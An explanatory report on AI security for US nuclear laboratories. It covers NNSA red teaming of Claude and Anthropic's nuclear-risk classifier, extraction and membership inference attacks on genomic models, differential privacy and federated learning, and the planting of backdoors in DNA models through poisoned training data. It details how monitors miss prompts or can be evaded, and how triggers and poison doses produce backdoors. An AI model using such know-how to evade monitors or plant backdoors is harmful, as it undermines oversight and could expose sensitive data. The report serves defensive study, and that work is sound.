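In April 2024, NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a Top Secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reports that Anthropic believed no leading AI model had been in such a setting before. The testers looked for ways people could misuse the model, for example to develop weapons. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

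Anthropic kept the findings private because they were sensitive, so outsiders don't know whether either model gave dangerous help, or how hard the testers had to work to get it. Both models are far weaker than the Claude models of late 2026, so even a reassuring result would be weak evidence that the newer models are safe.

After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency was able to write the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see because an indicator can describe a worrying conversation without containing the secret that makes it worrying. But some topics are presumably so sensitive that naming them would reveal a secret. NNSA would have had to leave those off the list, so the classifier might miss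 questions about them.

### Testing without sharing data

After turning the list into a classifier, Anthropic had to test it. Normally, experts would label a sample of real conversations as harmful or benign, and Anthropic would compare their labels with the classifier's. That wasn't possible here because Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations and NNSA had to protect classified information. Anthropic describes these limits on what a security agency and a private company could share as the hardest part of the project.

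They got around it with synthetic prompts, which are invented for the test rather than taken from users:

1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds of test prompts, some harmful and some benign.
3. Anthropic ran the classifier on the test prompts and sent the results to NNSA.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the labels that the prompts should have.
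5. Anthropic refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

The final number of prompts was a little over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

This method protected both sides' secrets, but it made the test easier. The same agency supplied the indicators and the example prompts, so the test probably contained the kinds of question that the classifier's builders already had in mind. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* also reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing. If the published results include prompts used in training, they probably overstate the classifier's performance. New prompts written by NNSA staff who had not worked on the project would make a fairer test.

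### What the test results imply

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. Anthropic took the lack of false positives as a sign that the classifier would not interfere with legitimate teaching, medicine and research.

How strong that sign is depends on the number of benign prompts, which can be estimated from the three percentages. (The calculations that follow are the author's own, not Anthropic's.) All of the errors were missed harmful prompts, so if h is the harmful share of the test:

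h × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962

This gives h = 0.038/0.052, or about 73%. In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would be harmful and only about 80 benign.

The classifier flagged none of the 80 benign prompts, but a sample this small can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 3.7% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true rate were f, the chance of no false positives in 80 benign prompts would be (1 − f)⁸⁰, which is 5% when f is about 3.7%.

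A rate of 3.7% might be tolerable if harmful conversations were common, but they are surely very rare. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, 10 million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them.

| Assumed false-positive rate | Harmful conversations flagged | Benign conversations flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
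| 3.7% of all benign conversations | 95 | 370,000 | 0.03%, or 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.01% of all benign conversations | 95 | 1,000 | 9%, or 1 in 12 |
| 3.7% of benign nuclear conversations, none of the others | 95 | 366 | 21%, or 1 in 5 |

No team of reviewers could keep up in the first case, but a small team could in the second, even though it would still spend most of its time on false alarms. To show that the false-alarm rate was as low as 0.01%, Anthropic would need to test the classifier on about 30,000 benign conversations without it flagging any of them.

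The first case is too pessimistic, however, because the benign test prompts were probably about nuclear topics, and a classifier is much less likely to wrongly flag a recipe or a tax return. The last row therefore assumes that one conversation in 1,000 concerns nuclear matters and that the classifier never flags any other kind. Under those assumptions, the number of false alarms is manageable even at the highest false alarm rate consistent with the test results. The test results therefore don't show whether the classifier is practical, and evidence from real conversations matters more.

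The classifier missed 5.2% of harmful prompts, but this may matter less because Anthropic describes it as a monitor. If it blocked answers, an attacker could keep trying until one request got through, whereas each new attempt gives a monitor another chance to detect the attacker. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in both of two conversations would be 0.052², or about 0.3%. They probably aren't independent, since someone who finds a wording that gets past the classifier can reuse it.

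### Results on real conversations

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, the company was already running it on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment. This partial coverage matters more than the 5.2% miss rate. If the classifier were run on one conversation in ten, for example, it would have less than a 10% chance of catching any given harmful conversation.

Anthropic reports that the classifier still performed well on real conversations, which were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones, but gives no detection or false-positive rate for them. It does describe some false positives, so the rate did not stay at zero. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events.

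A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, corrected these mistakes by reviewing several flagged conversations together. A conversation about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious by itself but ordinary beside many others about the same news story. This kind of second check could make even a high rate of false alarms manageable. If it correctly cleared 99% of the 370,000 false flags in the table's first row, 3,700 would remain. But it might also clear some real attacks, especially during a crisis, when an attacker's questions could look like curiosity about the news.

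The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's red teamers, who were sending deliberately worrying prompts in a routine exercise and didn't know it was running. Unannounced tests are valuable because testers can't adjust their behaviour to the defence. But this also means the red teamers weren't trying to evade the classifier, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch someone who was. The exercise produced the only successful detection Anthropic describes.

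### The sceptics' case

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf are among the critics of AI companies' role in nuclear matters. Their 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, *Fission for Algorithms*, is mainly about using language models to license nuclear plants, but three of its arguments are relevant to the classifier.

They argue that AI companies lack the experience and nuclear expertise to classify nuclear secrets or manage their misuse. The partnership addresses much of this objection, since NNSA did the red teaming, wrote the indicators and checked the test results. But Anthropic's staff and software still have to judge the unclear cases that come up every day, without the classified knowledge that might resolve them.

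Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that attackers can bypass any guardrail, because research has repeatedly found attacks that work on many different models. Vassilev's proof supports this conclusion. But a bypass may still be hard to find, and a separate classifier gives attackers a second system to fool. If the classifier flags conversations without alerting the user, attackers also have a harder time learning by trial and error. It is unclear how much protection this adds, because none of the published results come from prompts written to evade the classifier.

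The third argument is that a model trained on sensitive nuclear data will absorb it, and attackers may then be able to extract it. This is a serious concern for a laboratory that tunes a model on weapons data, but much less so for the public version of Claude, which was presumably never trained on such data.

A model that contains no classified information might still need a nuclear classifier. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper using only public information. The government then classified the work and made it illegal to distribute, as CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?* recounts. A language model that is good at combining public sources could produce similar designs for many more people. A paper design is still a long way from a weapon, because the builder also needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The classifier is therefore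 best seen as a modest addition to the controls on those materials.

### The partnership in 2026

A political dispute put the partnership in doubt. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to phase out the company's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported an NNSA spokesperson's statement that the Department of Energy was reviewing all of its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories were unsure whether they could keep using Claude. A court injunction later paused the phase-out,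 which gave them some relief.

Neither NNSA nor Anthropic seems to have said publicly whether the joint nuclear work survived that review. Anthropic did keep working with other security agencies. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* describes an exception for the National Security Agency, which is separate from NNSA. In June, a US official said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The break with the government was therefore incomplete, but these cases are weak evidence about whether the work with NNSA continued.

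Anthropic could keep running the classifier without the agency's help, because it already has the indicators. Updating it would be harder, since only people with access to classified information can say whether a new kind of question is dangerous. The signs of how much priority the company gives to nuclear risks are mixed. *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company was hiring analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. But its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, summarises catastrophic risks from autonomous AI and from chemical and biological weapons, with no separate category for nuclear risks.

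Anthropic hoped that other companies would copy the classifier. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. By early December 2026, no other company seems to have announced that it had implemented it. Some may have built similar filters without announcing them, since publicity can help people evade a filter.

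Federal testing of commercial models has also become harder to follow. An executive order in June 2026 asked companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the White House has kept its testing framework confidential, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Companies don't have to publish the results or say whether they took part, so NNSA may still be testing commercial models for nuclear risks without the public knowing.

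### Using the method for a laboratory's own model

Many staff at a weapons laboratory need to ask about nuclear weapons for their work. Livermore, for example, decided in 2025 to make Claude available to its whole workforce of about 10,000, partly to support research on nuclear deterrence, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* (2025). If cleared staff put 1,000 legitimate weapons questions to a model on a classified network, and the classifier treated them like the harmful prompts in its test, it would flag 948 of them. Reviewers would soon ignore the flags, including any that pointed to a real problem.

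On such a network, the topic of a question is a weak indicator of whether it is dangerous, because that depends mainly on whether the user has a need to know the answer. A guardrail would have to check each question against the laboratory's records of the user's clearance and current projects.

One option is to exempt approved users from the classifier. Anthropic does this with its classifiers for chemical and biological risks, and it controls who can get an exemption. But in a weapons laboratory, the exempt users would include the insiders who could do the most damage. It would probably be safer to let their questions through but log them, so that security staff could notice if someone began asking about a project they didn't work on.

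Other parts of the method would carry over with little change. A laboratory could use synthetic prompts to test a guardrail built by a supplier whose staff have no clearance. Reviewing several conversations together could help to find insider threats, because repeated questions about a colleague's project over a month are probably not innocent, even if a single question may be. Unannounced red teaming would work as well in a laboratory as it did at Anthropic.

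The classifier might be most useful on a laboratory's unclassified systems, where nobody should be discussing weapons secrets. It could warn staff who are about to enter restricted information into the wrong system by mistake, which is probably more common than espionage.

The classifier would be much less useful for a model that a laboratory had tuned on classified data from several projects. NNSA could write indicators for an uncleared company because the indicators only had to describe worrying conversations in general terms. To stop a tuned model from revealing one project's secrets to another project's staff, a classifier would have to recognise the secrets themselves. It would probably need training on them, and the laboratory would then have a second model to protect from theft and extraction.

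## Recovering sensitive training data from genomic models

A model trained on sensitive data may reveal some of it to people with no right to see it, a threat that Argonne's list calls a data confidentiality breach. Researchers can study this most easily in a model with public training data, because they can check its output against the originals. One such model is Evo 2, a DNA language model from the Arc Institute, trained on more than 8.8 trillion letters from public collections. It extends a short stretch of DNA into a much longer one by repeatedly predicting the next letter. If Evo 2 can reproduce long passages of its training data, a similar model trained on confidential genomes could probably do the same.

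### Extraction from Evo 2

*Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2. The attacker sees only the sequences the model returns, not its parameters or the probabilities it assigns to each letter. Most of the tests used DNA from bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosomes).

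The researchers split this part of the training data in two. They gave the attacker opening sequences of 300 or 500 letters from one half and kept the other half to check the results. The model continued each opening up to 30 times, for 5,000 letters each time. If at least eight of the continuations nearly matched, the attacker kept them as a candidate cluster, because a close match may mean the model has memorised training data.

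A cluster counted as a successful extraction if one of its continuations matched a record in the withheld half over at least 500 letters, with at least 99% of the letters the same. The opening did not count towards the match. Over 304 runs, the attack produced 888 clusters, of which 85 (9.57%) were successful. The longest match covered all 5,000 letters.

This rate is a share of clusters, and most openings produced no cluster. Across about 91,200 openings, the attack succeeded about once per 1,070. It was also slow, as each continuation took at least 100 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor, which implies roughly 80,000 processor-hours for the whole experiment. A laboratory could make the attack much harder by limiting each user's queries and looking for repeated requests to continue the same sequence.

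In another respect, the rate may be too low. If the model completed the same record that an opening came from, the result counted only if the withheld half contained a similar sequence. But an attacker who has part of someone's genome and wants the rest would be trying to complete that same record.

| Condition | Candidate clusters | Successful | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings of 150 letters | 32 | 1 | 3.1 |
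| Openings of 300 letters | 52 | 8 | 15.4 |
| Openings of 500 letters | 51 | 12 | 23.5 |
| At least 3 continuations agree | 14,535 | 380 | 2.6 |
| At least 8 agree | 888 | 85 | 9.6 |
| All 30 agree | 86 | 14 | 16.3 |
| Repetitive output stopped early | 338 | 32 | 9.5 |
| Repetitive output not stopped | 550 | 53 | 9.6 |
| mRNA instead of bacteriophages and plasmids | 115 | 4 | 3.5 |

The first three rows come from a subset of runs that allowed a comparison of all three lengths. Longer openings raised the success rate, but mostly by adding short matches. Across all 304 runs, 300-letter openings produced 22 matches of at least 1,000 letters, and 500-letter openings produced 23. Requiring more agreement also raised the rate but discarded most of the successes.

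The last row covers messenger RNA (mRNA), the copies of genes that cells use to make proteins. These records came from eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so they are somewhat closer to human data. Only one of the four matches passed the study's strictest filters, and it was 531 letters long.

### Memorised or merely common

A match with the training data does not prove that the model memorised the sequence. Genomes contain many repeats, and related organisms share long stretches of DNA. A model that had learned what bacteriophage genomes usually look like might produce a common sequence without having stored any particular copy.

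Mao and colleagues therefore removed repetitive output and required each continuation to match exactly one record in the withheld half. This left 22 of the 85 successes, covering 14 distinct regions of DNA. The repetition filter was essential. They also tried a method often used to find memorised passages in text, which is to check the outputs that are most predictable to the model. When they took the most predictable output from each of 27 runs, none matched the training data and 26 were too repetitive to pass the filters.

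They then looked for close relatives of the recovered sequences in the attacker's half of the data, because an attacker who already has a nearly identical sequence learns little from the model. Excluding sequences with a relative that was at least 99% identical left 11 of the 22 successes, and lowering the threshold to 98% left four. Three of those four overlapped in a single bacteriophage record, and the fourth came from a plasmid.

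The best evidence of memorisation therefore comes from two regions of DNA. Even these may have close relatives elsewhere in the 8.8 trillion letters, since the researchers searched only the bacteriophage and plasmid collections. Training a second model without the two records would be a better test, because that model could produce them only by general prediction, but it would be very expensive. The study is good evidence that training data can be extracted from a DNA model, but it is a poor guide to how much of a confidential dataset would leak.

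### Why models memorise

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make each next letter in the training data more probable. The model can improve its predictions for an ordinary sequence by learning patterns that many other sequences share. Those patterns help much less with a rare sequence, so the model can improve on it only by storing some of its details. Duplicated records are also at risk of being memorized, because every extra copy pushes the parameters in the same direction again.

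*Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with canaries, which are artificial records planted in training data to test for memorisation. Each canary was a random sequence of 64 letters. The researchers added 1, 5, 10 or 20 copies of each to sets of 1,000 ordinary sequences and trained four models on the combined data.

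Perplexity is roughly the number of options a model is choosing between. On a new random sequence, a model can do no better than guess among the four letters, so its perplexity is at best 4. The original Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, scored 4.00 on new random sequences. It averaged 3.20 on the canaries in its random training data, which it could achieve only by memorising some of them.

The effect of duplication was clearest in a small model built for the study. The researchers recovered 8–12% of its canaries when the training data contained one copy of each and 88–100% when it contained 20. They recovered every canary from Evo, which has 7 billion parameters, after a single copy in all three sets of real DNA. They had fine-tuned Evo by adjusting relatively few parameters, so this light form of fine-tuning evidently doesn't prevent memorisation. DNABERT-2 learns by filling gaps in a sequence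 instead of continuing it, and they recovered only about 12–15% of its canaries however many copies there were.

These rates are much higher than those for Evo 2, partly because the attack was stronger. It used the model's probabilities and started from the beginnings of known canaries. The small training sets also contributed, and they resemble those a laboratory might use to adapt a large model to a specialised problem. Fine-tuning on a few hundred sensitive records is therefore probably riskier than the Evo 2 results suggest.

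An obvious precaution is to remove duplicates from the training data. This has reduced language models' output of memorised text about tenfold, but Nemecek and colleagues found no tests of it on genomic data. Near-copies are also harder to remove from genomic data, because relatives share long sequences. The Evo result shows that a model can memorise a sequence even when the training data contain only one copy.

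### Membership inference

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record finds out whether it was in a model's training data. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If a hospital trained a model on patients with a particular disease, confirming that someone's record was in the training data would disclose their diagnosis. At a national laboratory, confirming a record's membership might disclose that researchers had tested a certain compound.

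Recovering training data is a more serious risk when the data is genomic, because as few as 30 to 80 single-letter variants can identify a person, according to *Biologically-Informed Hybrid Membership Inference Attacks on Generative Genomic Models* (2025). People also can't change their genome as they would a stolen password.

Membership inference works because models usually predict their training records a little better than new ones. Nemecek and colleagues tried it on 16 combinations of model and dataset. Given one training sequence and one new sequence, the attack would identify the training sequence 70–79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DNABERT-2 was about as vulnerable as the others, even though it had resisted extraction. A laboratory's failure to extract data therefore doesn't show that its model is safe.

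At 75% accuracy, the attack gives only weak evidence about one sequence, but an attacker may have many sequences from the same person. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, averaging ten would raise accuracy from 75% to about 98%. Real sequences from one genome are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller. The researchers also calibrated the attack with known training records, which an outsider would usually lack. Previous work on language models found that membership inference is barely more accurate than guessing when the training data is very large. Models fine-tuned on small, specialised datasets are again the most exposed.

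### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Suppose that M is a training method with some randomness in it, and that D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record. The method is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee. If ε is 0, a record has no effect on the result, so the model can't learn anything from it. A higher ε lets the model learn more but weakens privacy. The other term, δ, is a very small allowance for cases where the guarantee fails.

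If an attacker starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data, studying the model can raise this to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), ignoring δ.

| ε | e^ε | Attacker's maximum certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve less, but differential privacy with an ε of 8 still guarantees very little.

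Developers achieve the guarantee by capping each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. The noise makes the model less accurate, especially with small datasets, which most need protection but have few records to average it out. The same effect appears in a simple statistic. If a hospital publishes the share of its n patients who carry a genetic variant, it has to add an error of typically about 1/(nε). With an ε of 0.1 and 100,000 patients, the error is 0.01 percentage points. With 100 patients it is 10 percentage points, which would hide most rare variants.

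Two genomic studies found the same trade-off with differential privacy. Nemecek and colleagues recount that it protected models that predict traits from DNA but made them measurably less accurate. In the 2025 study of hybrid attacks, differential privacy made membership inference less successful but did not stop it.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If a person contributes five sequences and ε is 1 for each, ε for the person can be as high as 5. Relatives weaken the protection further because their DNA is correlated. The problem is more serious for weapons data, because differential privacy hides whether a particular document was in the training data but lets the model learn facts that appear in many documents. A classified design detail that appears in 1,000 reports could therefore leak even if the guarantee held for every report.

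### Federated learning at the laboratories

Federated learning keeps each site's raw data in place but doesn't stop the model from memorising it. After each round of training, each site sends its parameters to a server, which averages them into a new shared model. Any data memorised in those parameters leaves the site with them.

Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore built a prototype called Chandler this way. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) reports that the laboratories signed a memorandum of understanding to let them exchange parameters. Research on how to stop the model from memorising the data was still to come. The laboratories seem to have agreed to share the parameters before they knew how much training data someone could recover from them.

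An August 2026 update, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson 2026), deals mainly with engineering. It describes further training of Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters on recent scientific papers and the laboratories' own data. The team had largely solved a memory shortage, but long training runs still tended to fail, partly because the sites had to stay synchronised. The team is now adapting the system to train models of physical equations for the Genesis Mission. Nobody seems to have published a test of how much Chandler leaks.

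Argonne leads the development of APPFL, a federated learning framework with optional differential privacy and secure aggregation, which lets the server average the sites' updates without seeing any individual one. In *Scalable Cross-Facility Federated Learning for Scientific Foundation Models on Multiple Supercomputers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used APPFL to train a language model on 3.3 million chemistry examples, divided by topic among four DOE supercomputers. Over eight rounds, the shared model's error score fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and it consistently did better across all the topics than any site's own copy.

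This is good evidence that federated learning works across laboratories, but the measurements cover speed and accuracy, not leakage. Secure aggregation protects the updates during training but not the finished model. Only differential privacy limits what that model can reveal about a training record.

Oak Ridge and Argonne have tried to reduce the loss of accuracy. Normally, the participant with the strictest privacy requirement determines how much noise everyone adds. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL research boosts privacy, security in federated AI* describes a method that groups participants by their requirements, so that those with looser ones can add less noise. It was more accurate than existing methods with the same guarantees. A second tool puts a different hidden watermark in each participant's copy of the model, so the owner can trace a leaked copy to a participant. This may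 deter leaks, but it doesn't protect the data inside the model. Argonne National Laboratory's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Foundation Models* describes a project to develop privacy methods further for text, images and energy data.

### Leaving dangerous data out

The surest way to stop a model from revealing a record is to leave that record out of the training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. They did this to prevent misuse rather than to protect secrets. They kept bacteriophage genomes, so Mao and colleagues could test for them.

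Excluding sensitive data from training is particularly attractive for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their developers can't enforce guardrails on other people's computers, and refusals offer little protection. RAND researchers reported in 2026 that removing the safeguards from capable open-weight language models was cheap and easy. Restoring missing knowledge should be harder than removing refusals. However, researchers have since found that exclusion can be partly undone in open-weight genomic models, and Chan and colleagues conclude that it is not enough by itself.

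The most thorough test of exclusion used text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. The strictest version of their filter removed every document containing at least two suspicious terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training set. In a milder version, an AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

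The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of relevant text. This was more than ten times as much training as models with other safeguards could withstand.

The results may not carry over to stronger models. The unfiltered model answered only about 50% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%, so it had limited knowledge to lose. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search tool. None of the defences they tested withstood an attack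 that combined such prompts with further training.

That last weakness is useful to a laboratory with secrets to protect. The laboratory can leave classified documents out of the training data and supply them through retrieval, which lets it control access to each one. But retrieval requires sharing the documents themselves, and the three weapons laboratories chose federated learning because much of their data is hard to share.

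### How to classify a trained model

The clearest official rule on trained models comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which controls access to many human genomes collected for research. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model trained on this data, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval to use the data, and they may not keep it after the project ends. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) explains that such models may memorise and leak their training data. NIH described the rule as temporary but does not seem to have replaced it by early December 2026.

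Guidance on classified data is less complete. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand jointly recommended that organisations generally classify an AI system's output at the same level as its input data (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) prohibits US agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into AI systems that connect to the internet or lack the necessary accreditation. The notice does not cover how to classify a model trained on such information. NIST is drafting security controls that cover training data and model parameters.

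Until there is a specific rule, the safest policy is to handle a model, and by default its outputs, at the level of the most sensitive data used to train it. Extraction tests can show that a model leaks but can't rule out leaks, and differential privacy doesn't hide facts that recur across many records. A model could need a higher level than any of its sources if it combined separate facts into something more sensitive.

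Under this policy, a few classified documents could make an otherwise unclassified model unavailable to most of the staff. A lower level might be reasonable for personal data if the developers used differential privacy with a small ε for each person. It would be better to keep classified weapons documents out of the general model.

Keeping a model at the right classification level still doesn't enforce need to know. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* covers a reported plan to train commercial models on classified military data. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned that a model shared across the department could give staff information they weren't cleared to see. Applying the NIH rule would prevent this by limiting each model to people permitted to see all of its training data. For a model trained on several weapons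 projects, that might leave very few users, which is a strong argument for training a separate model for each project or using retrieval.

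## Poisoning the training data of DNA models

Genomic models can absorb harmful data as well as leak sensitive data. Most of their training sequences come from public archives that accept submissions worldwide, so an attacker could try to plant a backdoor by submitting doctored DNA. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, released in March 2026 and since revised) tested the last step of such an attack by mixing doctored sequences into the training data of two DNA models. The attack usually worked even when these sequences made up less than 1% of the data. One trigger never worked, for a reason that may help defenders.

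### Why public archives are exposed

Archives such as GenBank make it easy for many laboratories to contribute, which helps science but also gives an attacker many opportunities to submit poisoned data. Koilakos and colleagues cite a 2020 search that found more than 2 million contaminated entries in GenBank.

Errors can also spread from one archive to another. Dumitras and Pop's *Toward a “Poisoner’s Handbook” for Biological Databases* describes a gut bacterium that a major US database assigned to the wrong group around 2012. Other databases copied the mistake, and scientists at conferences began to remark on how common that group was in human stool. The error was corrected before it affected published results, but one reference site still listed the old classification in April 2026.

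That was an accident, and Dumitras and Pop point out that nobody knows whether the archives would detect deliberate changes. Many records also lack the information needed to check them. For microbes relevant to biodefence, about 60% of genomic records don't give the origin of the sample, and 18% name the wrong species or strain type. A laboratory that works on biological threats may well train its models on such records.

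### How the researchers planted the backdoors

The researchers chose two models that differ in size, design and training data. One was a small version of Evo 2 with 100 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the version that leaked bacteriophage DNA. It reads DNA one letter at a time and was trained on 2.88 million windows of 8,192 letters each. The other was a GENERator model with 800 million parameters. It reads DNA in tokens of six letters and was trained on about 1.34 million windows of 98,304 letters each.

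They tried three triggers on each model. The TATA box is a motif, or short recurring pattern, that helps switch on many genes. The CTCF motif is a site where a protein attaches and helps organise the folding of DNA. The nullomer is a short sequence that appears nowhere in the training data. In each poisoned window, the researchers inserted a trigger into real DNA and followed it with a fixed, repetitive stretch that they wanted the model to produce whenever the trigger appeared.

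The researchers also trained clean models with the same settings, so that only the poison could explain a difference in behaviour. They tested each trigger with 115 prompts: 50 of real DNA ending in the trigger, 15 of the trigger alone and 50 of real DNA without it. An attempt counted as a success if the model reproduced the planted DNA after a trigger.

### How much poison the attack needed

Neither model had a detectable backdoor until poisoned windows made up about 0.35% of those it had seen. Success then rose steeply.

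| Model | Trigger | Poisoned share when success reached about 80% | Success at higher shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | CTCF motif | 0.6% | 100% by a share of 0.69% |
| Evo 2 | TATA box | 0.63% | Above 92% from 0.76% |
| Evo 2 | Nullomer | 0.69% | Above 95% by 1% |
| GENERator | CTCF motif | 0.55% | Above 95% from 0.85% |
| GENERator | Nullomer | 0.80% | Above 95% by 1% |
| GENERator | TATA box | Never | No effect up to 2% |

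These shares are easy to misread, because the researchers added poison at an increasing rate and tested the same model at intervals. For Evo 2, suppose that N is the total number of poisoned windows, T is the total number of windows and f is the fraction of training completed. The model has then seen Nf² poisoned windows out of Tf, so the cumulative share is

Nf² / (Tf) = (N/T) × f

If the run ended with 1% poison, N was 28,800. At a cumulative share of 0.35%, the model would have been 35% of the way through training and seen 28,800 × 0.35², or about 3,500, poisoned windows. At 0.69% it would have seen about 13,700. The share, the number of poisoned windows and the amount of training all rose together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

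On ordinary DNA prompts without a trigger, the poisoned and clean models had nearly identical perplexity. Only one of the six comparisons showed a statistically detectable difference, and it involved the TATA box in GENERator, where the backdoor had failed. When a trigger was present, Evo 2's perplexity fell from between 3.1 and 3.4 to about 1.01, so the model was almost certain of every letter. A laboratory that checked only how well the models predict ordinary DNA would have missed all five working backdoors.

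The triggers didn't have to be exact. With one letter changed, the CTCF backdoor still worked 40% of the time in Evo 2 and 54% in GENERator. With two letters changed, the rates fell to 8% and 27%. Koilakos and colleagues conclude that natural variation between genomes could set off a backdoor by chance. The exact CTCF trigger appeared only three times in the Evo 2 training data, so a user's DNA is much more likely to contain a near match than the exact one. Near matches also help defenders, who can find a backdoor without guessing its exact trigger.

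### The exposure ratio

GENERator splits the TATA-box trigger into two tokens. The second token is the third most common of the 4,096 six-letter tokens and appeared about 31 million times in the training data, nearly always followed by ordinary DNA. The planted association had to compete with all of those examples. Koilakos and colleagues compare this to using "the" as a backdoor trigger in an English-language model.

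They measure the competition with an exposure ratio:

ρ = N_adv / N_nat

N_adv is the number of times the model saw the trigger followed by the planted DNA. N_nat is the number of times the trigger's last token occurred naturally. For the TATA box, ρ was about 27,000/31,000,000, or 0.00087. It was higher for the CTCF motif (0.00446) and the nullomer (0.00394), and the poisoning worked for both.

The ratio uses only the last token, so the researchers replaced each token in turn and measured how much the clean model's next prediction changed. Replacing the last token of the TATA box had 2.8 times the effect of replacing the first. Replacing any of the nullomer's four tokens had a strong effect. The poisoned model typically gave the first planted token a probability of more than 99% following the CTCF motif or the nullomer, but only 0.2% following the TATA box.

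The explanation is plausible, but it rests on one failure among three triggers, and their ratios differ only by a factor of about five. Koilakos and colleagues describe the CTCF motif's last token as a thousand times rarer than the TATA box's, but they seem to have confused its rank with its frequency. If the doses were similar, the ratios imply that it was only about five times rarer. The TATA box was also the shortest trigger, with two tokens against three and four, so its length may have contributed to the failure. Testing a two-token trigger with a rare last token would help separate the two explanations.

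Evo 2 is a stronger reason not to treat the ratio as a safety threshold. It reads single letters, so every trigger ends in a token that appeared roughly 6 billion times in training. The exposure ratio would be about 0.000005, far below that of the failed trigger, yet all three backdoors worked. The ratio is probably useful only when a model's prediction depends mainly on the last token. A laboratory could use it to decide which motifs to test first, but shouldn't assume that a trigger ending in a common token is harmless.

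### Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset

Most laboratories adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch, so Koilakos and colleagues also tested fine-tuning. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The 50,000 training windows came from human DNA around variants listed in ClinVar, a public database that doctors consult when they interpret genetic tests. The trigger was again the CTCF motif.

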